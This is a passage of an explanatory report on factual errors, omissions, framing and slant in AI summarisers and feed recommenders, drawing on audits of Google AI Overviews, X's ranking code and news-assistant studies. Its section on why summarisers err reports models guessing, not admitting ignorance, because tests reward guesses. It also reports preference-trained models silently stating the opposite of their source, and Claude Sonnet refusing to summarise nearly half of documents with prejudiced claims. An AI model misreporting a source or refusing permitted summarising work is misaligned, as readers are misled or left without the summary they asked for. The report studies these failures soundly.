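# Errors, bias and echo chambers in systems that summarise and recommend information

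## How summaries and recommendations decide what people see

Software shortens or orders much of what people read on a screen, and two kinds of system do most of this. A summariser turns one or more source texts into a shorter one. Today it is usually a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate text. A recommender system selects items for a user from a large pool and ranks them. Engineers developed the two separately and researchers still tend to study them separately, but a person who picks up a phone now meets both within a minute, sometimes in the same box on the screen.

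### Why people hand over the choice

The economist Herbert Simon wrote in 1971 that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Wojtowicz, Jain and Vincent (2024) apply his point to the internet in *Push and Pull*. Past a certain scale, somebody has to curate, and whoever controls the curation gains influence over what everyone else reads. New material can make the internet less useful if search does not also improve. According to Meta, most Facebook users have more posts waiting for them than they could browse in one session.

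So people let software select and condense information for them. Phones reduce a stack of notifications to a line or two, though Apple suspended this feature for news in January 2025 after it produced false alerts. Google places AI Overviews, short written answers with links, among its search results. Office software summarises meetings for people who missed them. In *I/O 2026*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), announced Daily Brief, a morning digest that draws on a user's inbox, calendar and task list, picks out what matters most and suggests next steps. Social media feeds have selected what users see for much longer.

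Summaries and recommendations do benefit users. A digest can save someone returning from leave an afternoon of reading old messages. AI answers also seem to encourage fuller questions. Kanchwala, in *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*, reported Google's figure that queries in AI Mode, its conversational search, are about three times as long as traditional ones. In *Attention, moral skill, and algorithmic recommendation*, the philosophers Schuster and Lazar (2024) criticise current recommender systems but accept that nobody can act effectively online without such tools, and that the tools can lead people to far more information of personal and political importance than they would otherwise find. They object that the tools can just as easily direct attention to the wrong things.

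In May 2026 Pichai said AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users, and Meta personalises the Facebook feed for more than 2 billion people. The AI Overviews figure is a better measure of exposure than of preference, because Overviews appear without users asking for them. Google's help page, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, says that they appear whenever Google's systems determine that they would be especially helpful, and that users cannot turn them off. Users can only choose a links-only filter after each search.

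### From source to summary

A summariser first retrieves its source texts. For a notification or a meeting this step is trivial, because the messages or the transcript are already at hand. For a search engine, it strongly affects the answer. Google explains in a guide for website owners that its model first turns the user's question into several related ones. If somebody asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, the additional queries might cover the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and prevention. Google's ordinary ranking systems then fetch pages for these queries from its index, the company's stored record of the web, so a page outside the index cannot contribute to the answer.

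Next, the software gives the model the question, the retrieved text and the developer's instructions, such as how long the summary should be and what tone to use. If the software leaves out a passage at this step, the model cannot use it in the summary.

The model then generates the text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token is a likely continuation of the input and the words already produced. Many older summarisers copied whole sentences from the source, whereas a language model composes new ones. This makes its summaries fluent, but it also means they can include sentences that have no basis in any source.

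The last step is display, which also affects what people see. An AI Overview includes links to supporting pages and may hide part of its text behind a "Show more" button. A notification summary has room for a line, and the reader has to open the messages to see what it summarises.

### From pool to feed

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind its "For You" feed, so researchers can follow a single post through a real recommender. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) did this in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, using the code released in 2025. When a user opens the feed, the software collects about 1,700 candidate posts, both from accounts the user follows and from others.

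The post they traced is a reply by a paying subscriber, considered for a viewer who does not follow that subscriber. One of about 35 sources of posts from unfollowed accounts retrieves it. Fixed rules discard it if it is more than 48 hours old, a duplicate, or something the viewer has already seen. Other services attach information, including the author's subscriber status and a measure of how well the post matches the viewer's interests. The post then goes to the ranking model, the part of a recommender that scores each item, usually by predicting what the user will do with it. X's model estimates 15 probabilities, including that the viewer will like, reply to or repost the post, and the software computes a weighted sum of them. The default settings multiply the score by 0.75 because the post is a reply, and by 0.75 again because it comes from outside the viewer's network, which leaves 0.5625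 of the original. Further filters can remove posts flagged as spam or gore. The remaining posts go into the timeline alongside advertisements and about twenty other modules.

Facebook's feed works in a similar way. Meta describes an inventory of available posts, thousands of signals about them, more than 100 prediction models and a final "relevance score" that sets the order. Where the pool is very large, a simpler model can narrow it down first. Meta's *Facebook Video AI system* describes one that picks about 1,000 videos before the detailed predictions begin. X has since replaced the prediction stage. In the documentation for its May 2026 release, X (2026) reports that it removed every hand-built feature and now relies on a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, to predict a viewer's actions from their history of likes, replies and shares. The predicted actions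 include blocking, muting and reporting, which lower a post's score.

After a recommender shows an item, the platform logs what the user does next. An engagement signal is a recorded action that the platform uses to train or score a ranking model. Some signals are deliberate, such as a like or a comment, while others are by-products of looking, such as the seconds a person spends on a photo. Both kinds feed into the next round of predictions. They include clicks caused by position bias, which is users' tendency to click on a post merely because it is near the top. Ranked feeds are usually compared with a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, with no ranking model. Facebook keeps something close to this in a separate tab.

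### Where the two pipelines meet

AI search uses both kinds of system. Ranking systems choose the pages, and a language model summarises them. If the answer to the lawn question recommends only herbicides, the retrieved pages may all have promoted herbicides, or the model may have dropped the passages on hand-weeding. In the first case, the summary might match its sources perfectly. The user would see the same answer either way, but an engineer would have to fix the two failures in different places.

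Condensing also removes context. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that older search engines ranked whole pages, whereas AI search can extract passages from several pages and recombine them. A reader on a herbicide maker's website can see whose advice it is, but the source is much harder to identify when the same advice is one clause in a combined answer.

Companies are also building language models into recommenders. Bekavac and Mayer found an optional layer in X's 2025 code in which Grok, the company's language model, attaches 13 annotations to each post. Four filters can remove posts based on those annotations. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has told investors that the company is working on merging language models with the recommenders behind Facebook, Instagram and Threads. User behaviour is also starting to shape summarisers. Google uses people's searches and feedback to improve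 its AI Overviews.

### Wrong, tilted, or changing the user

Complaints about these systems often mix three questions that need different evidence: whether the output is wrong, whether it is slanted, and whether it changes the person who sees it. An invented news story helps to separate them. In it, a trial finds that a new drug reduces migraine by two days a month on average, and that one patient in ten stopped taking it because of nausea.

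Checking a summary of this story for errors means comparing it with the story. A summary is faithful if its sources support everything in it, so one that says "The drug cures migraine" is not faithful. An unsupported claim is a statement that the sources do not back, whether or not it is true. If the summary adds that Canada has approved the drug, and the story never mentions Canada, the claim is unsupported even if Canada has approved it. If the journalist misreported the trial, a faithful summary repeats the mistake. An omission is the loss of something the reader needed from the source, such as the nausea. A sentence-by-sentence check will miss an omission if every sentence in the summary is accurate, as may be the case.

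It is harder to call a feed wrong, since ranking a post third makes no factual claim. The posts themselves can be false, but usually nobody has established this by the time the system recommends them. For this reason, Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, classified posts by the credibility of the websites they linked to.

Tilt comes from framing, the interpretation that emphasis, tone and selection give to the same facts. "Drug spares patients two days of migraine a month" and "One in ten give up on migraine drug" describe the same trial, and neither is false. Every short text has to emphasise something, so a single slanted headline proves little about the system that produced it. Implicit bias is a systematic tilt that a model picks up from its data or objectives, without any designer stating it as a rule. For example, a summariser trained largely on press releases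 might lead with the benefits in one drug story after another. Detecting such a pattern requires a large batch of outputs.

The last question concerns people, and inspecting outputs cannot answer it. A feedback loop is a cycle in which a system's output changes user behaviour, which then becomes the system's training data. For example, a reader taps two migraine stories because they were at the top of the feed, and training on those taps makes the model recommend more of them. If this continues, the reader may end up in a filter bubble, a narrow range of content produced by personalisation, with a feed full of migraine remedies and hardly any local politics. The reader's opinions may not have changed. An echo chamber is a setting in which a person meets mostly views they already hold and has them reinforced, whatever the cause. A group chat of patients who all distrust drug companies is an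 echo chamber even though no algorithm is involved.

A narrow feed therefore does not prove that people's views have changed. To show that, researchers have to compare people who used a system with similar people who did not, or follow the same people over time. They often measure affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other.

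### Why users rarely notice

Most of the faults above concern things that never reach the screen, so they are harder for readers to catch than a misprint in a newspaper. Readers of a summary can discover what is missing only by going back to the source, which uses up the time the summary saved. Someone scrolling through X sees the top of a ranked list, but no list of the other posts that were considered. Personalisation also makes it harder to find omissions by comparing notes, as readers of the same newspaper can. People expect their feeds to differ, so a missing story arouses no suspicion.

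Wojtowicz and colleagues propose a way to quantify this. In a list, attention falls with rank, and a formula widely used in the design of ranking algorithms gives the item in place *n* a weight of 1/log₂(*n* + 1). First place has full weight, third place has half, and tenth place has about 29 per cent. For an AI answer, they suggest giving full weight to everything inside the block of text, on the assumption that people read all of it, and no weight to anything outside. On this model, a source loses part of its audience when it slips down a list of links, but all of it when an answer leaves it out. This overstates the loss, since some readers do follow the links. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) spoke of billions of clicks a week from Google's AI features to websites, but we can't tell how often people look further without knowing how many answers produced those clicks.

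The way the answer is presented also discourages checking. CFG's *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society*, a think-tank report, argues that a list of search results makes people weigh several sources, whereas a single fluent, confident answer seems authoritative and complete even when its content is invented. Google warns users that Overviews "can and will make mistakes" and advises them to check important information in more than one place. This is sound advice, but people who follow it have to do the work that the feature is supposed to save them.

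Outsiders with technical skill can see only part of how a feed is ranked. The code that X released in 2025 contains 30 ranking weights, but Bekavac and Mayer found them all set to a default of 0.0, with the live values stored elsewhere. They could list the reactions that the system predicts but could not tell which ones raise a post's ranking. Li and Gao record that X published ranking weights for its newer system in August 2026. Even with these weights, a user looking at the feed cannot see which posts narrowly missed inclusion.

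## Factual errors and omissions in automatic summaries

Readers seldom compare a summary with its source, so most evidence on errors comes from journalists and researchers who do. They first made these comparisons by hand, but increasingly use a second language model. Their estimates of the share of unsupported claims in a summary range from about one in twenty to more than half. The estimates differ partly because systems and subjects differ, but much of the variation comes from what the researchers chose to count.

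### Kinds of error

Public broadcasters have published many examples. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a joint project of the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, journalists at 22 organisations put news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and compared the answers with the sources cited. In 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and published the first results in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Some errors are particular to summaries of conversations, and *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) catalogues these using 192 exchanges between a person and an AI assistant.

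| Error | What was true or in the source | What the summary told the reader | Example from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | US tariffs on Canada and Mexico were a punishment for failing to stop fentanyl trafficking | The tariffs fell on goods including "fentanyl-related items" | BBC/EBU |
| Invention | No council quotation in the cited article on a Birmingham bin strike | A quotation from a council spokesperson | BBC/EBU |
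| Wrong attribution | Ukraine's economy minister called a minerals deal "balanced and fair" | President Zelensky called it that | BBC/EBU |
| Merged stories | Elon Musk left his White House post; people also argued over whether he had given a Nazi salute | The argument led to the departure | BBC/EBU |
| Outdated fact | Pope Francis died in April 2025 and Leo XIV succeeded him | Francis is the current pope (late May 2025) | BBC/EBU |
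| Lost qualifier | A rule applies in one of the UK's four nations | The rule applies across the UK | Full Fact |
| Omission | A recipe comes with roasted beets and potato salad | It comes with roasted beets (a constructed example) | Ramnath and colleagues |

A checker can show that a summary contradicts a source by pointing to one passage, but has to search every source before calling a claim invented. Invented quotations are especially misleading because readers take quotation marks to mean the speaker's exact words. In the BBC/EBU study, 12 per cent of the 1,053 answers that quoted somebody directly had significant problems with the quotation. Some quotations were only partly invented, as in the bin strike answer, where Perplexity changed a union leader's "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" and kept the quotation marks.

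Lost qualifiers are harder to classify, because the source may support every remaining word even though the summary as a whole overstates it. Summaries of conversations often drop attributions such as "she said". Ramnath and colleagues found that 20.8 per cent of their summaries presented as fact something a speaker had merely said, for instance that an assistant "began looking up a recipe" when it had only announced that it would. They consider this harmless in small talk but a problem in a record of a bank's call with a client.

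Omissions are harder to judge than other errors because a summary has to leave things out. Ramnath and colleagues applied two standards to conversation summaries written by Llama 3.3 70B, a model from 2024. Under the milder standard, a summary failed if it skipped a whole turn in the conversation, and 29.7 per cent did, most often a turn in the middle. Under the stricter one, any missing detail counted as a failure, and 73.4 per cent failed, a figure the researchers regard as unrealistic. They also found that 70.3 per cent of the summaries contained at least one changed, misplaced or invented detail.

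### Why summarisers make these errors

A language model generates likely text, and the source it is summarising is only one influence on what is likely. For twelve years almost everything written about the papacy named Francis as pope, so a sentence naming him remained highly probable after his death. In one answer, Copilot named Francis as the current pope and then gave the date of his death. A model can also replace a speaker's real words with plausible ones. ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, as denouncing a "stupid trade war". He had said "It's a very stupid thing to do", and Radio-Canada's reviewer suspected that ChatGPT's version came from news reports paraphrasing him.

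Training tends to make this worse by rewarding models for answering rather than admitting they don't know. The BBC/EBU study cites researchers at OpenAI who argue that models learn to guess because standard tests give credit for lucky guesses and none for "I don't know". The assistants declined to answer only 0.5 per cent of the broadcasters' 3,113 questions, down from 3 per cent in an earlier BBC round.

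Safety training is a less obvious cause. It teaches a model not to spread falsehoods or prejudice, whereas a summariser's job is to report what the source claims, right or wrong. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, tested this conflict with 940 pairs of short documents. The documents in each pair differed only in their central claim, which agreed with what models have learned in one version and contradicted it in the other. Both versions presented the claim as the conclusion of a large study. All 22 models and training stages tested were more often faithful when summarising the version that agreed. The gap was 7.2 percentage points for the version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and 26.1 points for the version with 70 billion. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, 32.3 points, and reported only two-thirds of the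 contradicting claims as written.

Zahraei and colleagues traced much of the effect to preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Before this stage, the 70-billion-parameter version of an open model called Tulu 3 faithfully summarised 90.9 per cent of the documents with unsafe or prejudiced claims. Afterwards the figure was 36.3 per cent, and in 46.9 per cent of cases the summary stated the opposite of the source without notice to the reader. The test documents presented falsehoods with unusual authority, so the effect on everyday news is probably much smaller. Some failures were also easy to see, because the researchers counted refusals as unfaithful and Claude Sonnet refused to summarise nearly half of the documents with unsafe or prejudiced claims. The danger is greatest where the exact claim matters even if it is mistaken, as in a doctor's record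 of what a patient reported.

Some errors come from poor or conflicting sources. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes an Overview that gave the opening year of the Bob Marley Museum as 1987 instead of 1986. It had drawn on a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia page with conflicting information. Copilot's answer to the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford" was based on an article from 2006. Errors also occur when the system finds a good source. Google's system found the website of the Classical Music Hall of Fame, which lists the cellist Yo-Yo Ma as a member, but its Overview still claimed that there was no record of his induction.

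Extreme compression removes qualifiers first, because a sentence is usually still grammatical without them. It also pushes unrelated items together, as when Apple's withdrawn news feature condensed several phone alerts into one line, leaving little room to separate the stories. Short summaries can still be accurate. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) found that summaries by human writers were more condensed than those by five leading models, yet were rated more faithful to their sources.

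Many phones summarise messages on the device itself, which keeps the messages private but limits the model to a few billion parameters at most. A model of that size is less able to work out who did what across several terse messages. The evidence on whether small models are worse in general is mixed. *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025) tested older systems and found that all of them were about 80 per cent consistent with the source. BART-large, which has only about 400 million parameters, scored best. In the safety-training experiment, too, models became less faithful as their size increased. Small size probably does most harm when the input is ambiguous and the summary must be very short, as is normal for notifications.

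### Checking a summary claim by claim

To calculate an error rate, researchers divide a summary into atomic claims, which are single statements of fact. Suppose a summariser shortens the invented news story about the migraine drug to this: "A drug approved in Canada cuts migraine by two days a month on average, but one patient in ten gave it up."

1. The checker splits the sentence into three claims: Canada has approved the drug, the drug cuts migraine by two days a month on average, and one patient in ten gave it up. It replaces "it" with "the drug", so that each claim makes sense alone.
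2. It looks for passages in the source that bear on each claim.
3. It labels each claim. The source supports the second and third but never mentions Canada.
4. It divides the number of supported claims by the total. Two out of three gives a supported share of 67 per cent.

Real checkers often use finer labels. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) uses five. A claim is "clear" if a cited page states it outright and "vague" if the page supports it only in broader terms. It is "ambiguous" if the cited pages conflict and "incorrect" if one contradicts it, as when an Overview described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon but the page described a flyby. A claim is "omitted" if the cited pages don't mention it, so the label refers to an unsupported claim, not to something the summary left out.

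A summary consisting only of "The drug cuts migraine by two days a month on average" would have a supported share of 100 per cent, despite leaving out the nausea that made some patients stop taking it. To measure omissions, somebody has to list what the reader needs from the source and then check whether the summary contains it. Writing that list takes judgement and often expertise, which is partly why large studies more often measure support.

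Labelling tens of thousands of claims by hand is impractical, so a language model usually does it, and its mistakes affect the result. A judge model that mislabelled 10 per cent of both supported and unsupported claims would report that 10 per cent of the claims in a set of perfect summaries were unsupported. Error rates that high are realistic. *Averaging Bias* (2026) compared several judge models with an annotator's labels for 492 sentences from 100 summaries. The most accurate judge disagreed with the annotator on 10 to 14 per cent of sentences, depending on the test set, and the least accurate on up to 29 per cent.

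Xu and colleagues therefore had two people recheck 100 of their judge's verdicts, 20 for each label. The people agreed with 98, including all 60 verdicts of "ambiguous", "incorrect" or "omitted". In the other two, the judge had rated a claim as better supported than it was. The splitting step was less reliable because it missed about one fact in six, though nearly all the claims it extracted were sound.

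### From faulty claims to faulty summaries

Small error rates per claim become large ones per summary. Xu and colleagues found that 11 per cent of claims in AI Overviews lacked support. If errors struck each claim independently, any one claim would be sound with a probability of 0.89, and a summary with five claims would contain at least one unsupported claim with a probability of

1 − 0.89⁵ ≈ 1 − 0.56 = 0.44

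or 44 per cent. The average Overview in their data had about 13 claims, for which the same formula gives 78 per cent.

In 58 per cent of Overviews, at least one claim was unsupported. The other 41.9 per cent were fully supported, compared with about 22 per cent expected if errors were independent. Part of this gap arises because Overviews vary in length, and short ones contain fewer claims that could be unsupported. But errors also cluster within Overviews. In 64 of the 7,491 Overviews, no claim was supported, which would almost never happen in an answer of ordinary length if errors were independent.

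Errors cluster because the claims in one summary share causes. If the system retrieves a page about a different person with the same name, every date and job title taken from that page will be wrong. One error can also lead to another, because each new word has to fit the words already produced. When asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini denied that any had been, then suggested that the user was thinking of a science fiction film. Two astronauts had in fact spent nine months on the space station instead of the planned eight days. Subject matter also has an effect, because some questions make every sentence of the answer harder to get right.

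Because errors cluster, fewer summaries are faulty than the simple formula suggests, but the faulty ones contain more errors. The affected Overviews had about 2.5 unsupported claims each, compared with about 1.8 expected if errors occurred independently. A reader who finds one mistake in a summary therefore has good reason to distrust the rest.

### Audits of Google's AI Overviews

Xu and colleagues conducted the broadest audit of AI Overviews. Between 13 March and 21 April 2026, their software entered 55,393 trending US searches on 19 topics, using a fresh browser each time so that earlier searches could not influence the results. Google returned an Overview for 13.7 per cent of the searches. The rate was 64.7 per cent for searches phrased as questions and 9.5 per cent for the rest. The researchers downloaded the cited pages and checked 98,020 claims from the Overviews against them.

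The cited pages supported 89.0 per cent of the claims, did not mention 7.0 per cent, contradicted 2.7 per cent and gave conflicting information about 1.4 per cent. The 11 per cent total for unsupported claims is probably too high. The software did not read cited posts on social media and video sites, and if those posts supported every doubtful claim in the Overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3 per cent. Weather answers also scored badly because the forecasts on the cited pages had often changed by the time the software saved them. Support was among the highest for health answers, at 94.8 per cent of claims, and the researchers suspect that Google applies stricter rules to health answers.

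The audit also tested Google's description of Overviews as drawing on top web results. For the average Overview, 29.8 per cent of the cited domains did not appear on the first page of results for the same search. A user who scrolls down to check the answer may therefore find a different set of sources. Cited sites averaged 0.73 on a news credibility scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.61 for the first page as a whole, although the top three results scored slightly higher than the Overview's sources. More credible sources did not reliably lead to better-supported claims, so choosing better pages would solve only part of the problem.

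Oumi, an AI startup, ran an earlier test of Google's AI Overviews for *The New York Times* using SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, each with one known answer. According to The Decoder, Overviews answered 85 per cent correctly in October 2025, when they ran on Gemini 2, and 91 per cent in February 2026, after the switch to Gemini 3. Over the same period, the proportion of correct answers that the linked websites did not fully support rose from 37 to 56 per cent, which made correct answers harder for users to check.

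The second comparison rests on much less data than the first. According to Oumi's own account, *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), the rise from 37 to 56 per cent comes from the 158 questions for which it had usable Overviews and sources in both rounds. These figures are shares of all answers. As shares of correct answers, they are about 42 and 60 per cent, which is still a rise. In a larger set of 1,609 Gemini 3 Overviews, the linked passages supported 67 per cent of claims, and 39 per cent of Overviews were both correct and fully supported.

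Google spokesperson Ned Adriance said the study had "serious holes", objecting that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and does not reflect what people search for. The second objection is strong, since OpenAI selected the questions partly because at least one model had failed them. Webb replies to the first that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about three percentage points of their scores on a corrected version that Google prefers, which supports the study's accuracy figure. Neither objection addresses the finding that sources often did not support the answers.

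Medical questions produced the worst results. In September 2026, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (*Does the Citation Matter?*, 2026) submitted to Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. Google answered 96.4 per cent of them with an Overview. A classifier judged that the cited pages supported 47.1 per cent of the cited statements it could check. The classifier was stricter than people, and correcting for this raised the estimate to 56.7 per cent, with a margin of error from 45 to 69 per cent. Of all statements, 20.8 per cent asserted facts without a citation. One Overview told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which none of the cited pages advised.

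Because the physicians had listed what a good answer should contain, Agnoli and colleagues could also measure omissions. The Overviews earned 54.2 per cent of the available points for accuracy but only 21.6 per cent for completeness. Even within the accuracy score, they lost far more points for missing content than for false statements. The physicians wrote their criteria for somewhat longer answers, so brevity explains some of the shortfall, though not the false statements. For 2,065 questions, physicians had named a specific wrong or harmful claim to avoid, such as advice to test blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. At least one such claim appeared in 22.2 per cent of the Overviews for those questions. The Overviews did better on emergencies, giving appropriately urgent referrals in 94.9 per cent of cases.

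Medical Overviews with well-supported statements were no more accurate than the others, and those without citations scored about as well as those with citations. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that the model may answer from what it learned in training and attach sources afterwards, but they cannot confirm this from their data.

### News assistants in mid-2025

The most widely quoted error rate for AI and news is the BBC/EBU finding that 45 per cent of answers had at least one significant issue. The broadcasters put 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of the four assistants in May and June 2025, and journalists rated 2,709 answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31 per cent of answers, followed by accuracy at 20 per cent and missing context at 14 per cent. Gemini raised the average, with significant issues in 76 per cent of its answers, mostly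 because of sourcing, while the others ranged from 30 to 37 per cent. All four had similar rates of significant accuracy issues.

The quality of answers depended as much on the question as on the assistant. Excluding sourcing problems, 48 per cent of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war had significant issues, compared with 9 per cent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Assistants did badly on fast-moving stories because they combined articles published at different times.

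These figures describe systems that companies have since replaced, including ChatGPT running GPT-4o and Gemini running 2.5 Flash. The assistants were already improving. Among answers that the BBC reviewed, the share with significant issues fell from 51 per cent in December 2024 to 37 per cent six months later, although the first round included paid versions and the second used only free ones. EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to repeat the research on a rolling basis. However, in July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still relied on the October 2025 results.

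In a more recent but smaller study, Full Fact staff reviewed chatbots' repeated answers to 22 questions. They found many of the answers accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind any of the sensitive political questions. But chatbots still gave old figures and policies as current and left out caveats about where in the UK a rule applied. Although the 45 per cent figure is out of date, at least some of the faults behind it remain.

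### Why the rates differ, and what people would score

The studies measured different things, so comparing these numbers does not establish that Overviews are four times as unreliable on health as on other subjects.

| Study | Questions | What the researchers counted | Standard of comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches | Claims | Full text of all the cited pages they could read | 11% unsupported |
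| Webb | Difficult factual questions | Claims | Only the passages that Google linked to | 33% unsupported |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Long health questions | Statements with a citation | The pages cited for that statement | 43% unsupported, after correction |
| BBC/EBU | News questions | Whole answers | Journalists' ratings on several criteria | 45% with a significant issue |

The reported error rate depends on whether claims or whole summaries are counted. In the data from Xu and colleagues, 11 per cent of claims lacked support, but 58 per cent of Overviews contained at least one such claim. The rate also depends on what counts as support. If a fact appears in the third paragraph of a page and Google links to the first, Xu and colleagues count it as supported and Oumi does not. The questions differed too. More than half the Overviews in the first study concerned sport or entertainment, whereas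 the median health question ran to 31 words. Even for health, 5 per cent of claims were unsupported in one audit and 43 per cent in the other. Question difficulty, matching rules and judge models all differed between the two audits, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the gap.

Judging whether people would be better informed without the summary requires a comparison with what they would otherwise read, which these rates don't provide. Such comparisons are rare, but *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports one. The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had shelled. The chatbots challenged the false claims more often than the search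 engines. Questions with a false premise favour a system that can reply in sentences over one that returns links, so the result may not extend to ordinary searches.

People who condense long documents also misread, generalise and leave things out, so a human baseline would show how much error comes with the task itself. Liu and colleagues compared human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on material ranging from news to European law. Reviewers who did not know which was which preferred the human summary in 66 to 90 per cent of pairings, depending on the model. They rated the human summaries higher for faithfulness and informativeness, though GPT and Claude wrote more coherently.

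Earlier research had often reached the opposite conclusion. In *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries*, the human-written reference summaries scored worse than those of every model. Liu and colleagues attribute such results largely to checking claims against the source alone. Human writers often add true background from their own knowledge, and this method counts it as an error. When they verified claims against outside sources instead, the human summaries scored higher than the models' on all four scoring methods. The same bias would affect a human baseline for AI Overviews. A fair test would give people the same question, pages and word limit as the software, and would record separately whether each claim was true and whether the pages supported it.

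## Slant and stereotypes in automatic summaries

A summary can mislead even when the record supports every claim in it. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, used Google's Gemma model to summarise care records twice, changing only the person's gender. In one pair of summaries, Mr Smith, who was 84 and lived alone, was described as having a "complex medical history", no care package and poor mobility. Mrs Smith, also 84 and living alone, was described as independent and able to manage her personal care "despite her limitations". A care manager with time for one visit would probably choose Mr Smith, even if the record supported both summaries.

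Slant can enter a summary in at least four ways. The summariser may favour certain parts of its input, change the framing, mention some people's group identity more often than others', or state a conclusion more broadly than the source did. The evidence is weakest for the effect of input order and strongest for over-broad conclusions.

### Order of the input

Input-order bias is a summariser's tendency to favour material in certain positions in its input. If a search engine passes pages to its language model in order of rank, this bias would give the top page a second advantage over the rest.

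Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, tested whether the order of source articles affects summaries of news about abortion. Ma assembled 40 sets of three articles of similar length, one supporting abortion rights, one opposing them and one neutral, and gave each set to Gemini 2.5 Flash in all six possible orders. The prompt asked for a short neutral overview that fairly represented all sides. Ma then compared the 240 overviews with their sources on shared wording, similarity of meaning and factual consistency.

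Only similarity of meaning depended reliably on the order of the articles. Whatever its stance, an article resembled the overview more closely when it came first, by 0.02 to 0.04 on BERTScore, where 1 is a perfect match. Scores for second and third place did not differ. Order explained about 7 per cent of the variation in scores for supportive and neutral articles and 4 per cent for opposing ones. The effect is modest, and a similarity score cannot show whether the overview dropped an argument that a reader would have wanted.

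Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, looked for a similar tendency within single documents. They used four models that are now old: GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion, and Phi-3-mini. Each summarised 1,000 broadcast news interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. The researchers split every source into thirds and flagged a summary if it was clearly closer in meaning to the beginning than to the middle. On average, they flagged 5.94 per cent of summaries. That emphasis may have been appropriate in some cases, such as when a review opened with its verdict.

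In a broader test, Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, gave 13 open models groups of articles about the same event from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. Changing which articles came first made no significant difference to the quality or political balance of the summaries. This is compatible with Ma's result, because a summary can echo the first article slightly without giving its side more room. Both experiments used inputs of less than about 5,000 words, and order may matter more in longer ones.

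### Framing

Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, measured how often summaries push one interpretation of events. They collected 15,499 short summaries of BBC articles, written by 27 systems. One article was about a study of mislabelled meat in South Africa. The human-written summary reported that shops had sold donkey, water buffalo and goat as burgers and sausages. One system wrote instead that the country "has been hit by a growing scandal". The facts may support both summaries, but only the system's wording pushes readers towards a particular reaction.

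A summary counted as framed if its emphasis, omissions, wording or attribution of blame made one reading of the event stand out. Three GPT models voted on every summary, and an expert in framing analysis labelled 320 of them to test this jury. The expert agreed with 77.8 per cent of the jury's "framed" verdicts, but also found framing in 16.3 per cent of the summaries that the jury had passed. Pastorino and Moosavi used these two rates to correct their totals. If the jury called 60 of a system's 100 summaries framed, the corrected rate would be

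0.60 × 0.778 + 0.40 × 0.163 ≈ 0.53

or 53 per cent. That happens to be about the rate for human-written summaries of political news. For health and science, the human rate was 31 per cent. Larger models such as GPT-4, Claude and Llama often exceeded the human rates, and nearly all of them did so on politics. Small models such as BART often scored lower, partly because their summaries were too poor to convey a clear interpretation.

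Systems trained on the human-written summaries in the same collection had framing rates 8 to 19 percentage points lower than their counterparts without that training. This suggests that much of the framing comes from how a model was trained and is not an inevitable result of brevity. However, all 27 systems date from 2024 or earlier, and the label "framed" does not indicate which side the framing favoured.

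Alessa and colleagues used a cruder measure, change of tone. They had GPT-4o-mini label each source and each summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the label changed in 21.86 per cent of cases. For reviews, the rate was about 15 per cent for three of the models but 34.5 per cent for Phi-3-mini. More than half of each model's changes were towards neutral, and reversals between positive and negative never exceeded 4 per cent of summaries, so it would be misleading to call all the changes bias. Typically, an enthusiastic review became a lukewarm one. The next section describes an experiment on whether altered reviews affect what people buy.

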